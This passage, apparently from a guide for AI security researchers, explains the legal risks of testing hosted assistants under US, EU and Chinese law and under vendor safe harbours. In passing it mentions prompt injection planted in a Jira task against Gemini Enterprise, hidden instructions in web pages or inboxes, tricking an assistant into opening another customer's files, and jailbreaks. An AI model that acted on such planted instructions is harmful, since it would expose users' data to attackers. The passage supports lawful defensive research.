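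If Shortlist's app were sold in China, Noor's report could therefore reach a government ministry within days, probably long before a fix. The EU's narrower rule is better for researchers who worry about this, because a government with a list of unpatched flaws could use them or lose control of them. China also generally bars researchers from publishing a flaw before the vendor has a fix, and from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor.

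### The legal risk of testing without permission

Noor can attack a coding assistant on her own laptop without using anyone else's computer. But when she tests Shortlist, the vendor's servers process everything she types, and under anti-hacking laws, the legality of that access usually depends on whether the owner has allowed it.

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids people from accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second part narrowly, so that it covers people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them but not people who misuse information they were entitled to obtain.

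Someone who types an odd prompt into their own account therefore has a reasonable defence. The defence is weaker if the prompt returns another customer's files, because those files were closed to them. Courts have not settled how the law applies when the assistant has permission to open the files and the user tricks it into doing so.

Under a US Department of Justice policy in place since May 2022, federal prosecutors should decline Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases against people who were doing good-faith security research. The research must aim to test or correct a security flaw, avoid harm to the public, and mainly serve to make products or their users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet isn't covered.

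This policy protects researchers less than a law would, because the department can change it and it doesn't bind state prosecutors, other countries or a company that wants to sue. It also covers only security research. Testing whether a chatbot discriminates against some job applicants may be just as useful, but the researcher would have more trouble showing that the problem was a security flaw.

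US copyright law also forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. An exemption for good-faith security research covers programs on devices that the researcher has lawfully acquired. If the program runs on someone else's system, the owner or operator has to authorise the research. The exemption can therefore protect someone testing Cursor on their own laptop, but it offers little protection to someone testing a hosted assistant without permission.

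In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress, who decides on these exemptions every three years, refused a separate exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' main obstacles, such as losing their accounts, came from vendors' terms of service, which an exemption would not have changed, rather than from the ban on bypassing technical measures.

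EU law leaves the protection of security researchers mostly to national governments. It encourages them to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers and to exempt researchers from civil liability, but doesn't oblige them to do either. So the legal risk of the same test may differ between member states.

The Cyber Resilience Act gives researchers some protection when they report flaws. Anyone may send a flaw to a national response team or ENISA, the recipient must keep the information confidential, and a report doesn't by itself increase the sender's liability. Researchers can also ask a response team to pass a report to the vendor anonymously. These protections don't excuse an offence committed while finding the flaw. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, ENISA's platform had no way to submit voluntary reports when it opened, so researchers had to contact a response team by other means.

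### What a vendor's safe harbour promises

A safe harbour fills some of these gaps because the vendor owns the system and can authorise the testing. In a typical clause, the vendor promises not to sue and states that it considers research under its rules to be authorised. Many vendors also waive any terms of service that would otherwise forbid the research. The owner's written authorisation makes prosecution less likely too, because it makes unauthorised access hard to prove.

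The promise binds only the vendor that makes it, which is a particular weakness for AI products. Behi's attack on Gemini Enterprise started from a Jira task, so Google's permission covered only part of the test. Behi avoided most of the danger by creating both accounts and attacking no one else. A researcher who put hidden instructions in a public web page or a stranger's inbox could harm people who never agreed to take part, and no vendor can waive those people's rights.

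If a vendor excludes jailbreaks from its programme, its safe harbour, the promise not to sue, may not cover someone who tests for them, even if the vendor would want to know about a serious one. Vendors could fix this by separating that promise from the list of flaws they pay for. If vendors worry that people who misuse a chatbot would then claim to be researchers, they could still require testers to use their own accounts, keep records and report what they find promptly, which few people with bad intentions would do.

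Publication can also end the protection. A researcher who published without the written notice that Anthropic requires would break its rules and could no longer count on the safe harbour, even if the delay was Anthropic's fault. A clause that continued to protect researchers after a fixed period, such as 90 days, would remove this problem.

A vendor that promises not to sue may still close a researcher's account, perhaps because an automated system mistakes the testing for abuse. A researcher who plans to test a hosted assistant for weeks should ask the vendor to confirm in writing which accounts and methods it allows.
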